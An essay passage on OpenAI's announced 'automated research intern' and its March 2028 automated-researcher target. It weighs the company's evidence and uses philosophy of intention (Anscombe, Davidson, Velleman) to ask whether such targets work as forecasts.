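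These figures show that researchers used the agents heavily, which suggests the agents helped them, since people seldom keep using a tool that doesn't. But heavy use doesn't establish that the agents could do an intern's job. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that most of the evidence was about spending and that OpenAI had assessed its own work.

The data on completed tasks are more relevant. In the six months before the announcement, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human 4–8 hours. Later that month, according to Constantin, OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan said its models could complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so these results are compatible with its claim.

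OpenAI's claim to have met its goal seems fair. The company doesn't seem to have invented an easy definition of the intern at the last minute, because Heaven had described it in March as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But OpenAI never said publicly what share of such tasks the intern had to complete, or how much help it could have. Altman had also said that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and OpenAI didn't say in September how many it was using. The goal was loose enough that OpenAI could probably have made the same claim somewhat earlier, or with somewhat weaker results.

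### Intention and prediction

OpenAI named a target month, worked towards it and announced success that month. That could be a self-fulfilling prophecy or an intention that the company carried out. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between intending and predicting with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they relate to the basket in opposite ways, as *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) explains. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should correct the list. The shopper should instead change what is in the basket, because his error is, in Anscombe's words, "not one of judgment but of performance".

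OpenAI's researchers had September 2026 as a target to work toward, but an investor who took the date as expert testimony about where AI was heading was treating it as a prediction. A company can also dishonestly claim to have met a target by relaxing the milestone. The March 2028 goal leaves some room for this. Altman first called it a "true automated AI researcher", while OpenAI's September post describes a system that works under human supervision. The two descriptions may be compatible, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing a test now for whether the goal has been met.

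Anscombe's distinction would be less useful if intending something always meant predicting it too. Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), many philosophers think that people who intend to do something believe that they will. If they are right, OpenAI would have to forecast an automated researcher by March 2028 in order to sincerely intend to have one by then, and Altman's remark that the company might totally fail would have been as odd as Grice's sentence.

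It didn't sound peculiar, probably because people often try to do things they aren't sure they can do. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. *Why Cognitivism?* examines the usual arguments that intending to do something entails believing one will do it, and finds none of them compelling. There does seem to be some limit, since, as the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out, few philosophers would say that people who put their chance of winning the lottery at one in a million intend to win it. A sincere target is therefore weak evidence about the future. It suggests that the company thinks success is a real possibility, but not necessarily a likely one.

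The philosopher David Velleman would reject the choice between intention and self-fulfilling prophecy, because he thinks intentions are "self-fulfilling expectations". In his theory, people want to understand what they are doing, so expecting to do something gives them a motive to do it. OpenAI's target would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but so would any ordinary plan, such as having soup for lunch. Bratman objected that the theory would also give someone who expects to trip on a step a motive to trip. Similarly, OpenAI might expect to lose some of its best researchers to rivals, but that would not make it try to lose them.

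Another of Davidson's objections to treating intentions as beliefs is that the reasons for them are usually quite different. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will make advanced AI cheaper and help to make it safe. Those are reasons to build one, but they aren't evidence that it will exist by March 2028. Evidence would be something like the rate at which agents are learning to finish longer tasks without help. Outsiders who want to use a company's target as a forecast should look for this kind of evidence, and OpenAI's September data are a better place to find it than its original announcement.

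Even if Velleman is right, OpenAI could have set the same two dates in secret and still had its intern by September 2026. Publishing them sped up the work only if it attracted money or staff OpenAI wouldn't otherwise have had, and nobody has shown that such help made the intern arrive sooner. Coding agents were improving quickly at other companies too, and eleven months is a short time to turn new investment into working data centres. The March 2028 date gives outsiders more than twice as long to affect the result.

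Unlike a prediction, an intention is also something people can give up without having been wrong. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI published its September data, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wrote in the same post that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, the company may have found the problem too hard or decided to wait. In either case, an investor who had borrowed money expecting OpenAI to meet that date would be in trouble.
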